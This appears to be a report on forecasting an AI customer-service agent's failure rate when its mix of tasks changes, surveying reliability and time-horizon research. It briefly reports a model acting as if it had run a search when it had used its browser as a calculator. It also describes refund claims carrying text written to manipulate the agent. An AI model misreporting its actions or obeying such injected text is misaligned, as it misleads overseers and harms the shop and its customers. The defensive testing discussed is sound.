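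Borrowing evidence in this way helps with small classes, but the borrowed evidence can dominate the estimate. In the experiment by Tunctürk and colleagues, only two chemicals had a single hazard statement. Three models each read the pages on those two about ten times without a mistake. Yet the upper ends of their estimated failure probabilities in that class were 7.6%, 11.5% and 13.7%. The differences came from the harder class, where the models had failed in 0%, 10% and 43% of their runs. Borrowing is reasonable if trouble with long entries is a sign of trouble with short ones, but misleading if the two skills have little to do with each other.

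Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues exclude agent workflows from HIP-LLM because the tasks in them can affect one another through memory or tools. Tunctürk and colleagues still apply it to an agent, but their agent read one saved page at a time, which is close to answering separate questions. The shop's agent writes to a database that it later reads, so a wrong address entered on Monday can produce a wrong answer about a delivery on Thursday, even if the agent starts every task in a fresh session.

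The most useful result for the shop is about whether to count runs or substances. Tunctürk and colleagues submitted each of nine substances ten times to each of three models, for a total of 270 runs, and excluded three runs because of server errors. They also calculated how a system would perform if the three models voted on each hazard statement. Their main analysis treated every run as independent evidence. Since repeated runs on one substance mostly end the same way, they then repeated the analysis with each substance counted once.

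| System | Estimated failure probability, counting runs | Estimated failure probability, counting substances |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.05% to 3.6% | 0.4% to 33.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 8.2% to 12.6% | 11.9% to 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 33.9% to 37.7% | 32.7% to 56.4% |
| Majority vote of the three | 3.6% to 6.2% | 4.8% to 40.7% |

The ranges became six to fourteen times as wide. The best model was clearly better than the worst when runs were the unit, but with substances as the unit even their ranges overlapped slightly, and nobody could tell whether voting was better or worse than using the best model. These ranges reflect only the choice of prior, so the full uncertainty is larger.

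Uncertainty about the operational profile mattered much less. Tunctürk and colleagues had no usage log and assumed that 20% of requests would concern substances with a single statement. When they let that share vary from 5% to 35%, the range for the voting system widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points, while counting substances widened it to about 36. They chose 5% and 35% for illustration, and nine substances are very few. Even so, the shop should establish how many separate cases its log contains before it refines its estimates of the shares.

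Multiple claims from one customer can also make the shares less certain. If one business customer had filed 20 of the 48 large claims, the shop would have closer to 29 independent claims, and each interval in its table would be about 6.5 percentage points wide instead of 4.

### Whether an agent's tasks have a distribution at all

All of this assumes a stable distribution of tasks, which an agent may not have. Rabanser and colleagues point out that deployed agents have to cope with migrated databases, changed data formats and updated tools, and that conditions drift away from those of the original tests. An agent with open-ended tasks can also receive requests unlike any in its log. If this is true of the shop's agent, its profile summarizes past requests but can't be relied on to describe future ones.

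The shop can reply that it needs only classes that cover all requests, including one for anything else, and shares that stay reasonably steady, rather than a list of every possible message. It can also enforce the limits of the use with a filter that sends every unfamiliar request to a clerk and ordinary code that caps the size of a refund. The measurements by Rabanser and colleagues fit this reply, since reliability has improved moderately in simulated customer service and barely on open-ended assistant tasks. This gap suggests that more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, although other differences between the two tests could also explain it.

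The reply seems good enough for order-status questions. It is weaker for refunds, because a label limits the kind of request but not what the request contains. A refund claim can include a photograph or a forwarded email with text written to manipulate the agent. Someone who writes such a text is looking for one that works, not drawing at random from past refund claims, so the failure rate on honest claims doesn't show how often the manipulation will succeed. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues separate security from reliability for this reason, and Rabanser and colleagues leave deliberate attacks out of their measurements. An operational profile describes ordinary customers, so the shop has to test against dishonest ones separately.

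Customers also adapt to the agent. If it grants refunds within seconds, more people will probably ask for one, and some will tell others what wording worked. The 24% forecast is based on a period when clerks answered most of these requests, and the clerks' records can't show how customers will treat a different system.

A class of tasks can also lose its limits while keeping its name. For example, the managers may eventually let the agent settle disputed deliveries by searching couriers' websites and reading whatever it finds there. The profile would still have a row for disputed deliveries, but those tasks would now involve parts of the open web, so the doubt about whether their distribution is stable would fully apply.

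For the narrower role, the shop can at least check its forecast quickly. If refunds make up 24% of the new use, the first 500 tasks should include about 120 of them, give or take 10 or 20. If 175 arrive, the forecast was wrong and the shop should redo its calculations with the observed shares. This count wouldn't reveal a change within a class, such as customers sending the expected number of refund requests but harder ones. Staff would have to read a sample of the requests to notice that.

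## Recalculating the failure rate for a new mix of familiar tasks

The managers' first proposal sends the agent more small refunds and no new kinds of task. All three task classes are already in the log, so the shop can keep the failure rate it observed in each class and change only the shares. If $w'_k$ is the new share of class $k$, the failure probability for the new use is

$$p'=\sum_k w'_k\,p_k .$$

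Based on the clerks' records, the shop expects refunds to grow to 24% of the agent's work. After Christmas, refunds might reach 30% and address changes might also increase, so the shop calculates the failure rate for both mixes.

| Task class | Observed failure rate | Share in the log | Forecast share | Share after Christmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order-status questions | 0.05% | 80% | 64% | 50% |
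| Address changes | 0.2% | 15% | 12% | 20% |
| Refunds under $50 | 1% | 5% | 24% | 30% |
| Estimated failure rate, all tasks | | 0.12% | 0.30% | 0.37% |

For the last column, the sum is 50% × 0.05% + 20% × 0.2% + 30% × 1%, or 0.365%. The agent has not changed, but its failure rate has tripled because refunds, the class with the highest failure rate, make up a share of its work six times as large.

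With the forecast shares, the agent would make about 37 mistakes in 12,500 tasks instead of 12 in 10,000. The extra 25 would all come from refunds that clerks used to handle. If the clerks also got about 1% of those refunds wrong, the total number of mistakes would be about the same as before, and customers may be no worse off.

The new estimate is less certain than the old one, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 0.14 percentage points instead of 0.03. Nearly all of that error comes from having only 500 refunds. For an upper bound, the shop can calculate each class's bound at 98.3% confidence, so that all three hold at once at least 95% of the time, and then weight them by the new shares. This gives about 0.9% for the mix after Christmas. That is probably higher than it needs to be, because the same method gives 0.32% for the old mix, where the direct calculation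 gave 0.19%.

### A bound for records without failures

A simpler formula applies to a system that has passed every test. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017) developed it in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* for nuclear protection systems, which must shut down a reactor after many different kinds of incident. Testers simulate each kind as often as they expect it to occur, but that expectation may be wrong.

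Suppose that class $k$ has had $n_k$ tests and no failures. The chance of the whole clean record is the product of $(1-p_k)^{n_k}$ over all the classes. As with a single class, a set of failure probabilities is compatible with the data if this chance is at least $\alpha$. Since $(1-p)^n$ is never more than $e^{-pn}$, every compatible set satisfies

$$\sum_k n_k\,p_k \le \ln(1/\alpha).$$

The sum on the left is the number of failures that the tests would have produced on average, so at 95% confidence it can be at most about 3.0. The bound is the largest failure rate $\sum_k w'_k p_k$ that fits within this limit. Raising $p_k$ uses up the limit in proportion to $n_k$ and raises the failure rate in proportion to $w'_k$. The worst case therefore puts all the expected failures in the class with the largest new share for its number of tests, which gives the bound

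$$q=\max_k\left(\frac{w'_k}{n_k}\right)\ln(1/\alpha).$$

When the new shares match those in the tests, every ratio is $1/N$ and the formula reduces to the earlier $3/N$. Bishop and Povyakalo illustrate a mismatch with 3,000 failure-free tests in five classes. In the new use, class 3's share rises by ten percentage points and class 5's falls by the same amount.

| Class | Tests | Share of tests | New share | New share divided by tests |
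|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 0.00033 |
| 2 | 540 | 18% | 18% | 0.00033 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% | 0.017 |
| 4 | 720 | 24% | 24% | 0.00033 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50% | 40% | 0.00027 |

The bound is about 0.001 with the original shares and about 0.04 with the new ones. It rises because the record has only six tests in class 3, too few to rule out a high failure rate there. (The simple formula gives 0.051 for the new shares because its approximation is loose for so few tests.) Most of the other 2,994 tests no longer help. By the simple formula, the record is equivalent to only about 59 tests drawn from the new mix.

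If the testers know that class 3 will grow, another 300 tests of that class, a tenth of the original number, bring the bound for this change back to about 0.001. If any of the five classes might gain ten points, the same 300 tests leave a worst case of about 0.0022, which now comes from class 1. To keep the bound at 0.001 whichever class grows, the testers need 300 extra tests of every class, or 1,500 in all.

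### Where to spend further tests

Extra tests should go first to the class whose new share is largest relative to the number of tests it has had. To keep the original bound, a class needs extra tests equal to the total number of tests already run times the increase in its share. If the shop's 10,000 tasks had all succeeded, the shop would need 2,500 more tests on refunds, 500 more on address changes and no more on order-status questions for the mix after Christmas.

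The shop's log contains failures, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly, but refunds are still the best class to test. Another 500 refunds would cut the standard error of the 0.37% estimate from 0.14 to about 0.10 percentage points. Another 5,000 order-status questions, probably the easiest tasks to collect, would leave it at 0.14.

If testers think a rare class of task makes up one in a million demands but it could be as common as one in 10,000, the bound on the failure rate could rise a hundredfold. Bishop and Povyakalo suggest a minimum number of tests for every class. With 50 rare classes and a minimum of five tests each, this adds at most 250 tests to the 4,600 needed to support a failure rate of one in 1,000 at 99% confidence. A tester who knows nothing about the future mix has to run far more, because any class might make up the whole of it. To support the same failure rate at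 95% confidence, each class would need about 3,000 tests without a failure.

Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020), in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, turned this into a procedure for self-driving cars that move to a new city. The cars report the situations they meet, the manufacturer updates each class's share, and engineers test the classes whose shares have grown, continuing until the estimated risk is back below its limit. They estimate a class's failure probability as $1/(n+2)$ after $n$ tests without a failure. This estimate is an average over possible values instead of a worst case, and it gives a failure rate of about 0.014 in the five-class example after the change.

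### Earlier attempts to avoid retesting

Telephone companies faced the same problem whenever they introduced a new service, because retesting a whole exchange was expensive. Wohlin's 1995 paper, *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing*, proposed estimating how many faults remained in each part of the software and simulating how soon the new use would trigger them. In his invented example, the software had passed a test that required an average of 50 time units between failures. Under the new use, the gaps before the first six simulated failures were all 30 units or less, so the engineers would have to look for more faults before the change. Wohlin said the method would have to be tried before anyone could know whether it predicted the reliability users would see.

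Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, compared predicted bounds with failure rates for two programs with known faults. He scaled a bound on the failure rate by how much more often each piece of code would run in the new use. For a program that decides when to shut down a reactor, the bound rose about 115-fold when the inputs changed from mostly typical values to an even spread over the whole range. The failure rate, which Bishop calculated from the measured rate of each fault, also rose steeply but stayed below the bound. Failure rates for the second program, which analyses antennas, also stayed within their bounds. These results are encouraging, although a worst-case bound is easier to satisfy than a precise forecast.

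Both methods locate faults in particular parts of the code. An agent's misunderstanding of a complaint isn't located in any particular part, so classes of task are a more practical unit for the shop.

*Operating Experience of Programs and Changing Demand Profile* (Ehrenberger, 2014) groups a program's past runs by the path each took through the code. To bound the failure rate under a new mix, its formula multiplies the upper bound for each path by the square of that path's new share of use, then adds up the results. In an example with 30,000 runs without a failure, one path grew from 10% of use to 80%, and the bound rose from one in 10,000 to between six and seven in 10,000. The Bishop and Povyakalo formula gives about eight in 10,000 for the same example.

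The gap is much wider for the changed mix in the five-class example, where Ehrenberger's formula gives about 0.006 but the true bound is 0.04. Squaring the shares works if they match the record, but it understates the risk from a class with few tests that is still only a modest part of the new use. Bishop and Povyakalo showed that the formula is valid only in special cases, so the shop shouldn't rely on it.

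### Importance weighting

Machine-learning researchers use a similar calculation, called importance weighting, that works one task at a time. Each logged task gets a weight equal to the new share of its class divided by the old share. For the mix after Christmas, an order-status question has a weight of 0.625, an address change 1.33 and a refund 6. The shop's 12 failures then count as $4\times0.625+3\times1.33+5\times6=36.5$ failures in 10,000 tasks, or 0.365%, the same rate as before. If the log had no failures, the Bishop and Povyakalo bound would rise by a factor of 6, the largest weight.

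Large weights make an estimate unstable by making it depend on a few tasks. One more failed refund in the log would have raised the estimate from 0.37% to 0.43%, while one more wrong answer about an order would have barely changed it.

A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, define it as a fraction of the $n$ tasks with weights $v_i$:

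$$\frac{\left(\sum_i v_i\right)^2}{n\sum_i v_i^2}.$$

For the shop this is 42%, as if the log held 4,200 tasks from the new mix. That is optimistic, because the formula does not account for which tasks fail. Refunds have both the largest weight and the highest failure rate, so the standard error is 0.14 points, about what 2,000 tasks from the new mix would give. Maia Polo and Vicente also prove that weighting by additional features can never raise the effective sample size in the long run, which is another reason to keep the classes broad.

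*Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) tested how well reweighting predicts accuracy. One image classifier was right about 97.5% of the time on clear photographs of faces and 91% on blurry ones. When the share of blurry photographs rose from 1% to 30%, its accuracy fell from 97.4% to 95.6%. Reweighting by blurriness alone predicted the new accuracy with an average error of 0.16 percentage points.

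The predictions were worse when the classes captured only part of the change. Chen and colleagues moved eight language models from one set of questions about pairs of sentences to a more varied set. Their predictions were off by 3.6 points on average and 5.9 at most, while assuming the old accuracy still held would have been off by 6.2 on average. In a harder test, the error was 16.9 points with a single poorly chosen feature and 0.6 after they added several others. Even the best of these results, an error of 0.16 points, isn't precise enough to reassure the shop, because it is larger than the agent's whole observed failure rate of 0.12%.

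### When the rate within a class changes

All of these methods assume that the failure probability within each class stays the same when the mix changes. For this to hold, Ehrenberger requires the data that reach a given path to be distributed in much the same way in the old and new uses. If they are not, the engineers must divide the path further.

The shop has a specific reason to doubt the 0.37% estimate, because clerks may have been handling most claims for damaged goods themselves. If those claims raised the agent's failure rate for refunds to 2.5%, the estimate for the mix after Christmas would be about 0.8%. Any rule or habit that decided which refunds went to the clerks could have a similar effect.

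The assumption that outcomes for the same inputs will stay the same often fails in other fields. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* that the most common natural change across five tabular datasets was in the outcomes for the same inputs. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) found that reweighting by inputs recovered at most 15% of the performance that models had lost on real data. Sometimes reweighting made the results worse, probably because the samples were too small.

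Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, reached a more hopeful conclusion from 680 studies in which researchers at 65 sites repeated the same social-science experiments. Adjusting for participants' age, education and other recorded traits didn't fully explain why results differed between sites. But the unexplained difference was often smaller than the difference in recorded traits, when they measured both on a suitable scale, so the difference in traits could help to set a margin of error. They warn against applying this where the recruitment method changes. The shop makes a change of that kind when it gives the agent refunds that clerks used to choose to handle themselves, so it can't assume that the unexplained difference is small.

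The shop's staff can check directly by running the agent on a random sample of the 2,500 refunds that the clerks handled. They can do this in a test copy of the order system and judge the results by the usual failure rule. If the agent fails on much more than 1% of the sample, the shop should replace the old refund rate or split the class.

OpenAI has used a similar method to forecast misbehaviour in its chat models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a new model write the next reply in conversations from an earlier model's deployment, then compared its rate of misbehaviour with the rate after release. To isolate the effect of changed use, they gave GPT-5.4 conversations from its predecessor's deployment and from its own. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the rates on the two sets of conversations differed by a factor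 of about 2.5 at most.

Differences between the simulation and the live service caused larger errors. In the worst case, GPT-5.4 used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search 21 times as often as predicted. The shop's test copy therefore has to behave like the real order system. Williams and colleagues also found that rates typically varied more within one deployment than between successive models, although OpenAI was adjusting the models' instructions at the time. The shop should compare refund failures month by month, and if the rate has drifted, the most recent months are probably the better guide.

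Once the new mix is in use, the shop can split any change in the failure rate into two parts. With $p'_k$ now standing for the rate observed in class $k$ under the new use, the change is

$$\sum_k (w'_k-w_k)\,p_k+\sum_k w'_k\,(p'_k-p_k).$$

The first sum is the effect of the change in mix, and the second is the effect of changes within the classes. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) gives a more careful version, comparing outcomes only on the kinds of input that both uses share.

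Suppose that 15 of the first 750 refunds after Christmas fail, a rate of 2%, while the other two classes keep their old rates. The overall failure rate then rises from 0.12% to about 0.67%. About 0.25 percentage points of that rise come from the change in mix, as forecast, and 0.30 from refunds failing more often. But the old refund rate is based on only five failures, so even if nothing about refunds had changed, there would be about a one in eight chance of seeing an increase this large in their failure rate. The staff would probably learn more by reading the 15 failed requests. If most of them concern damaged goods, the class is too broad. If they are ordinary returns that the agent used to handle correctly, the shop should find out whether the agent or the order system has changed.

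## Estimating failure on kinds of task the agent has never done

Clerks have handled every refund between $50 and $5,000, so the agent's log has no failure rate for the shop to reweight for these large refunds. From the clerks' records, the shop estimates that large refunds would make up about 2% of the agent's work under the managers' second proposal. But customers may claim more often once refunds arrive within seconds, so the shop also works out what would happen if the share reached 10%.

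### What the log leaves open

Let $u$ be the share of the uncovered class, $p_{\text{new}}$ its failure probability, and $p_{\text{old}}$ the failure probability for the familiar mix of tasks. If the familiar classes all shrink in proportion to make room, the failure probability for the whole use is

$$p'=(1-u)\,p_{\text{old}}+u\,p_{\text{new}}.$$

The shop's estimate of $p_{\text{old}}$ for the mix after Christmas was 0.365%. If large refunds make up 10% of use, the familiar tasks contribute 0.9 × 0.365%, or 0.33%, to the overall failure rate, and the large refunds contribute between 0 and 10%. The overall rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.33% to 10.3%. The width of this range equals the uncovered class's share of use, so adding a million more order-status questions to the record wouldn't narrow it. Even at the forecast share of 2%, the rate could be anywhere from 0.36% to about 2.4%.

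Direct tests narrow the range quickly. If the agent handles 300 large refunds without a failure, the 95% upper bound for that class is about 1%, and the upper figure for the whole use falls from 10.3% to about 0.43%. This calculation assumes that the observed rates for the three familiar classes are the true rates. If the shop instead combines upper bounds for all four classes, set so that all four hold at least 95% of the time, the upper figure is about 1.0%, mostly from small refunds.

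The shop shouldn't count on seeing no failures, though. If the agent failed on 1% of large refunds, the same rate as on small ones, it would have only about a 5% chance of completing 300 without a failure. On average it would fail on three, and three failures would put the bound for the class at 2.6% and the overall figure at nearly 0.6%.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Staff have to judge every test, so the managers may ask whether they can infer the missing rate from the record instead. Suppose the shop's policy requires someone to inspect returned goods before any refund above $50. Two agents could handle small refunds identically, even if only one of them waits for the inspection report on a large refund. Both would produce the same log, with the same 12 failures, because the log contains no large refunds. The managers couldn't tell from it whether their agent would get nearly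 every large refund right or nearly every one wrong. Any estimate for large refunds has to assume something about how they relate to the tasks in the log.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what such an assumption has to cover for classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. If a classifier $h$ has error rate $e_{\text{old}}(h)$ on familiar inputs, its error rate on new ones satisfies

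$$e_{\text{new}}(h)\le e_{\text{old}}(h)+\tfrac{1}{2}d+\lambda .$$

The term $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ measures how different the old and new inputs are. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers of the type under study, between how often the two disagree on the old inputs and how often they disagree on the new ones. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of old and new error rates that any single classifier of that type can achieve.

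An assessor can estimate the first term from the record and the second from new requests that nobody has judged. But $\lambda$ depends on the correct answers to the new tasks. If large refunds follow rules that conflict with those for small ones, no single classifier does well on both and $\lambda$ is large. Anyone who relies on the old record assumes that $\lambda$ is small. The shop can't put numbers into this formula, because its agent takes actions and doesn't belong to a fixed family of classifiers, but it also lacks the correct answers to the new tasks.

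The difficulty remains even when the new inputs closely resemble the old ones. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a theorem by Ben-David and Urner about a very favorable case. The correct answers follow the same rule in both uses, every kind of new input is at least half as common in the old data as in the new, and the distance $d$ is zero. Some classifier of the type under study also makes no errors in the new use. Yet no learning method can guarantee a low error rate there unless the number of examples grows with the number of possible inputs. A kind of task the agent has never done lacks this overlap with the old data.

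These are worst cases, so they don't show that extrapolation usually fails. Whether it works depends on the tasks. Researchers have tested several ways of linking familiar tasks to unfamiliar ones.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

Some encouraging early evidence comes from image recognition. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared the accuracy of many models on familiar and unfamiliar data, including everyday photographs, satellite images and pictures of wildlife. Models that were more accurate on familiar data were also more accurate on unfamiliar data, and the relationship was nearly linear. It held across model designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training, but was weaker for some artificially corrupted images and for a set of tissue images.

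Such a line describes a group of models, and the shop has only one agent. To draw the line, the shop would need judged results from several models on both small and large refunds, and it could use those same large refunds to test its own agent directly. The line also doesn't necessarily mean that models are equally accurate on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, since the best model on familiar tasks can remain the best on unfamiliar ones while failing far more often.

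*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) avoids judging the new answers by measuring how often pairs of models give the same answer. When accuracy follows a line, agreement follows nearly the same one, so researchers can estimate the line from agreement alone. The shop could run several models on the clerks' old claims and compare their decisions. But models that misread the policy in the same way would agree and look accurate.

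The correlation can also reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that mistakes in the training data, combined with irrelevant features of the inputs, can make the models that do best on familiar data do worst on unfamiliar data. Shortcuts can have the same effect. Suppose the clerks approved nearly every small refund and engineers tuned several agents to match them. The agents that learned to approve everything would score best on small refunds and pay out the most unjustified large ones. A strong record is a sensible reason to try one agent before another, but it doesn't give a failure rate for the new kind of task.

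### Predicting success from the features of a task

An assessor can also try to predict how hard each new task will be. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, did this for coding agents with item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different tests. It gives each agent an ability $\theta$ and each task a difficulty $\beta$, and predicts

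$$\Pr(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}} .$$

Normally, a task's difficulty, $\beta$, is estimated from the results of agents that have tried it. Ge and colleagues wanted to predict $\beta$ for tasks that no agent had tried, so they had a language model rate each task on features such as how much specialised knowledge it required and how easily someone could check the result. They also used another model to turn each task's text into numbers, then fitted a formula that predicted difficulty from the ratings and these numbers.

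They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The simple forecast in the table uses only average success rates on other tasks. The last column gives the AUC when the difficulty model was trained on the results it was predicting.

| What they held out | Simple forecast | Forecast from task features | Results already seen |
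|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks from SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Tasks from SWE-bench Pro (harder repairs) | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Tasks from GSO (making programs faster) | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| All of SWE-bench Pro | 0.57 | 0.67 to 0.70 | 0.91 |
| All of GSO | 0.64 | 0.72 to 0.74 | 0.91 |

The last two rows are the closest to an uncovered class. The features still helped in those rows, but a score of 0.70 means the method ranks a failure above a success in three out of ten comparisons. Ge and colleagues call these predictions a coarse first estimate. They also excluded agents whose language model or supporting software appeared in none of the other benchmarks, because their method can't handle them.

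AUC measures only the ranking. Halving every predicted failure probability wouldn't change the AUC, so the shop couldn't tell from even a high score whether large refunds fail 1% or 5% of the time. Some published scores don't measure prediction on new tasks. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.937 for a similar difficulty model, but on results used to fit the model, so that figure belongs with the last column of the table.

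The request doesn't contain all the information that helps predict failure. On SWE-bench Verified, the language model's ratings had an AUC of 0.79 when based on the problem statement alone, and 0.85 when also based on the code, the tests and a correct solution. The shop has the clerks' decisions for old claims, which are much like a correct solution, but not for new ones. Ratings of this kind are most useful for choosing which large refunds to test first.

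### From short tasks to long ones

The most studied measure of a task's difficulty is the time a person needs to complete it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has people and models attempt the same tasks, mainly in software, and fits a logistic curve that relates a model's chance of success to the logarithm of human time. From this curve it calculates the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon doesn't describe how long an agent can run by itself.

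Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a simple explanation for the decline. If a long task is a chain of small steps, and one failed step ruins the whole, then each extra minute of human work carries the same risk, which is called a constant hazard. With a 50% horizon of $T_{50}$, the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t)=2^{-t/T_{50}} .$$

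Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of one-day tasks should complete a quarter of two-day tasks. The same formula gives the horizon for any other success rate $r$ as $T_{50}\ln r/\ln 0.5$. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it.

A constant hazard implies that the 50% horizon is about three times as long as the 80% horizon, and the first comparisons were fairly close to this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on the method, found 50% horizons four to six times as long as 80% horizons.

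Hamilton (2026) then fitted a Weibull curve, $S(t)=e^{-(t/s)^k}$, where $s$ sets the time scale and $k$ sets how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if $k=1$ and falls as a task goes on if $k$ is lower. The fitted $k$ was below 1 for every model and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard.

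A user who needs a reliable agent still has to choose a curve. The next table shows the longest task each curve allows for an agent with a 50% horizon of 100 minutes. The logistic column uses the average slope for METR's software tasks, and the Weibull column uses $k=0.6$, which Ord gives as typical.

| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic curve | Weibull curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 minutes | 100 minutes | 100 minutes |
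| 80% | 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 90% | 15 minutes | 8 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 99% | 87 seconds | 30 seconds | 5 seconds |

The curves agree at 50%, where METR has most of its evidence, and differ 17-fold at 99%. Ord reports that for the curves fitted to METR's data, the Weibull 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic one. The data don't show which curve is right, since Hamilton found that each fitted better for seven of the 14 models. METR publishes no 99% horizon because doing so would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The shop's agent already succeeds on 99.88% of its tasks, so the shop is interested in the high-reliability end of the curve, which nobody has measured well.

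### What a time horizon leaves out

A falling curve also doesn't show how the risk of failure changes during a task. Ruiqi Zhao points out in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can look like a declining hazard. Suppose that half the tasks of every length carry a constant 10% risk per minute of human work and the other half a constant 1% risk. Among very short tasks, the average risk is 5.5% per minute. Among hour-long tasks, the agent fails almost all the hard ones before the end, so those it hasn't yet failed are nearly all easy, and the apparent risk drops to about 1% per minute. When Zhao simulated a mixture of constant hazards, a Weibull fit gave $k=0.53$.

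Repeated runs suggest that real tasks are mixed in this way. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third. These tasks are close in length to GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that every run had the same outcome in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data. The figure would be about 60% if the fitted success probabilities were right and the runs were independent. A 50% success rate is therefore a better guide to how many tasks a model can do than to its chances on any one of them.

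An agent may also make more errors in the early steps of a task when the whole task is longer. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step used the previous result and two numbers from lists in the prompt. The first 24 steps of a 48-step chain were identical to a separate 24-step chain. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when they began the longer one. On a second model, with chains of 48 and 96 steps, the gap was 31.5 percentage points. The largest cause of the gap on both models was the longer lists in the prompt.

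Assuming a constant hazard would have badly overestimated success here. Squaring the 24-step success rate of 87% predicts that about 76% of runs will complete 48 steps, but Zhao's results imply that at most 22% did. When Zhao set the second half as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate value, the error rate fell to about that of a short task. Both models were small and the chains weren't agent tasks, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Even so, the shop may do better to split a complicated claim wherever ordinary code can check an intermediate result, such as the total value of the returned goods.

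### Task length in other kinds of work

Outside software, the time a task takes a person is often a much weaker guide to whether an AI will succeed at it. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge how 41 language models performed on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from across the American economy. About 60% of the answers were usable without edits. The success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks ten times as long. With a constant hazard, it would have fallen from 60% to 0.6%, and with METR's average slope for software, it would have fallen to about 17%.

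The slope also varied between occupations. In about half of the job families, a tenfold increase in length lowered success by 3.5 to 9.7 points, and in the rest Mertens and colleagues couldn't detect any relationship. They concluded that the relationship doesn't carry over from one domain to another. An online shop therefore can't use a slope measured for programmers, or even for other office workers, without checking it.

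METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from nine benchmarks. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. For questions about videos, the length of the video was only weakly related to difficulty. In a set of freelance programming jobs, METR detected no difference in how well OpenAI's o1 model did on expensive and cheap jobs. Similarly, a $3,000 refund claim at the shop is harder than a $40 one only if it involves different goods, evidence or rules, but managers could easily assume it is harder because more money is at risk.

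Even within METR's own software tasks, difficulty doesn't rise steadily with task length. Nguyen and Fithian modeled difficulty with a flexible curve instead of a straight line, and the curve predicted success on groups of tasks they had left out better on all 12 of their measures. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 added much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They see no reason to expect longer tasks to follow the straight line, and a check that assumes one wouldn't reveal a bend beyond the data.

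The horizons are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both exponential and logistic curves to results on mathematical programming puzzles, and treats the resulting horizons as summaries of one benchmark, not as fixed properties of a model.

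Tasks that require judgement may be a separate problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, covers longer and more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models continued to improve quickly where a program could check the answer. But when the models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. A full return with a matching receipt resembles the work a program can check, while a disputed delivery, where the customer and the courier contradict each other, may be closer to the work that requires judgement.

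### Testing a link on the agent's own record

Before relying on any of these links, the shop can test them on classes whose results it already knows. It leaves one class out of the log, predicts that class's failure rate from the others, and compares the prediction with the actual rate. The simplest prediction is the pooled failure rate of the remaining classes.

| Class left out | Predicted failure rate | Observed failure rate |
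|---|---|---|
| Order-status questions | 0.40% | 0.05% |
| Address changes | 0.11% | 0.2% |
| Refunds under $50 | 0.07% | 1% |

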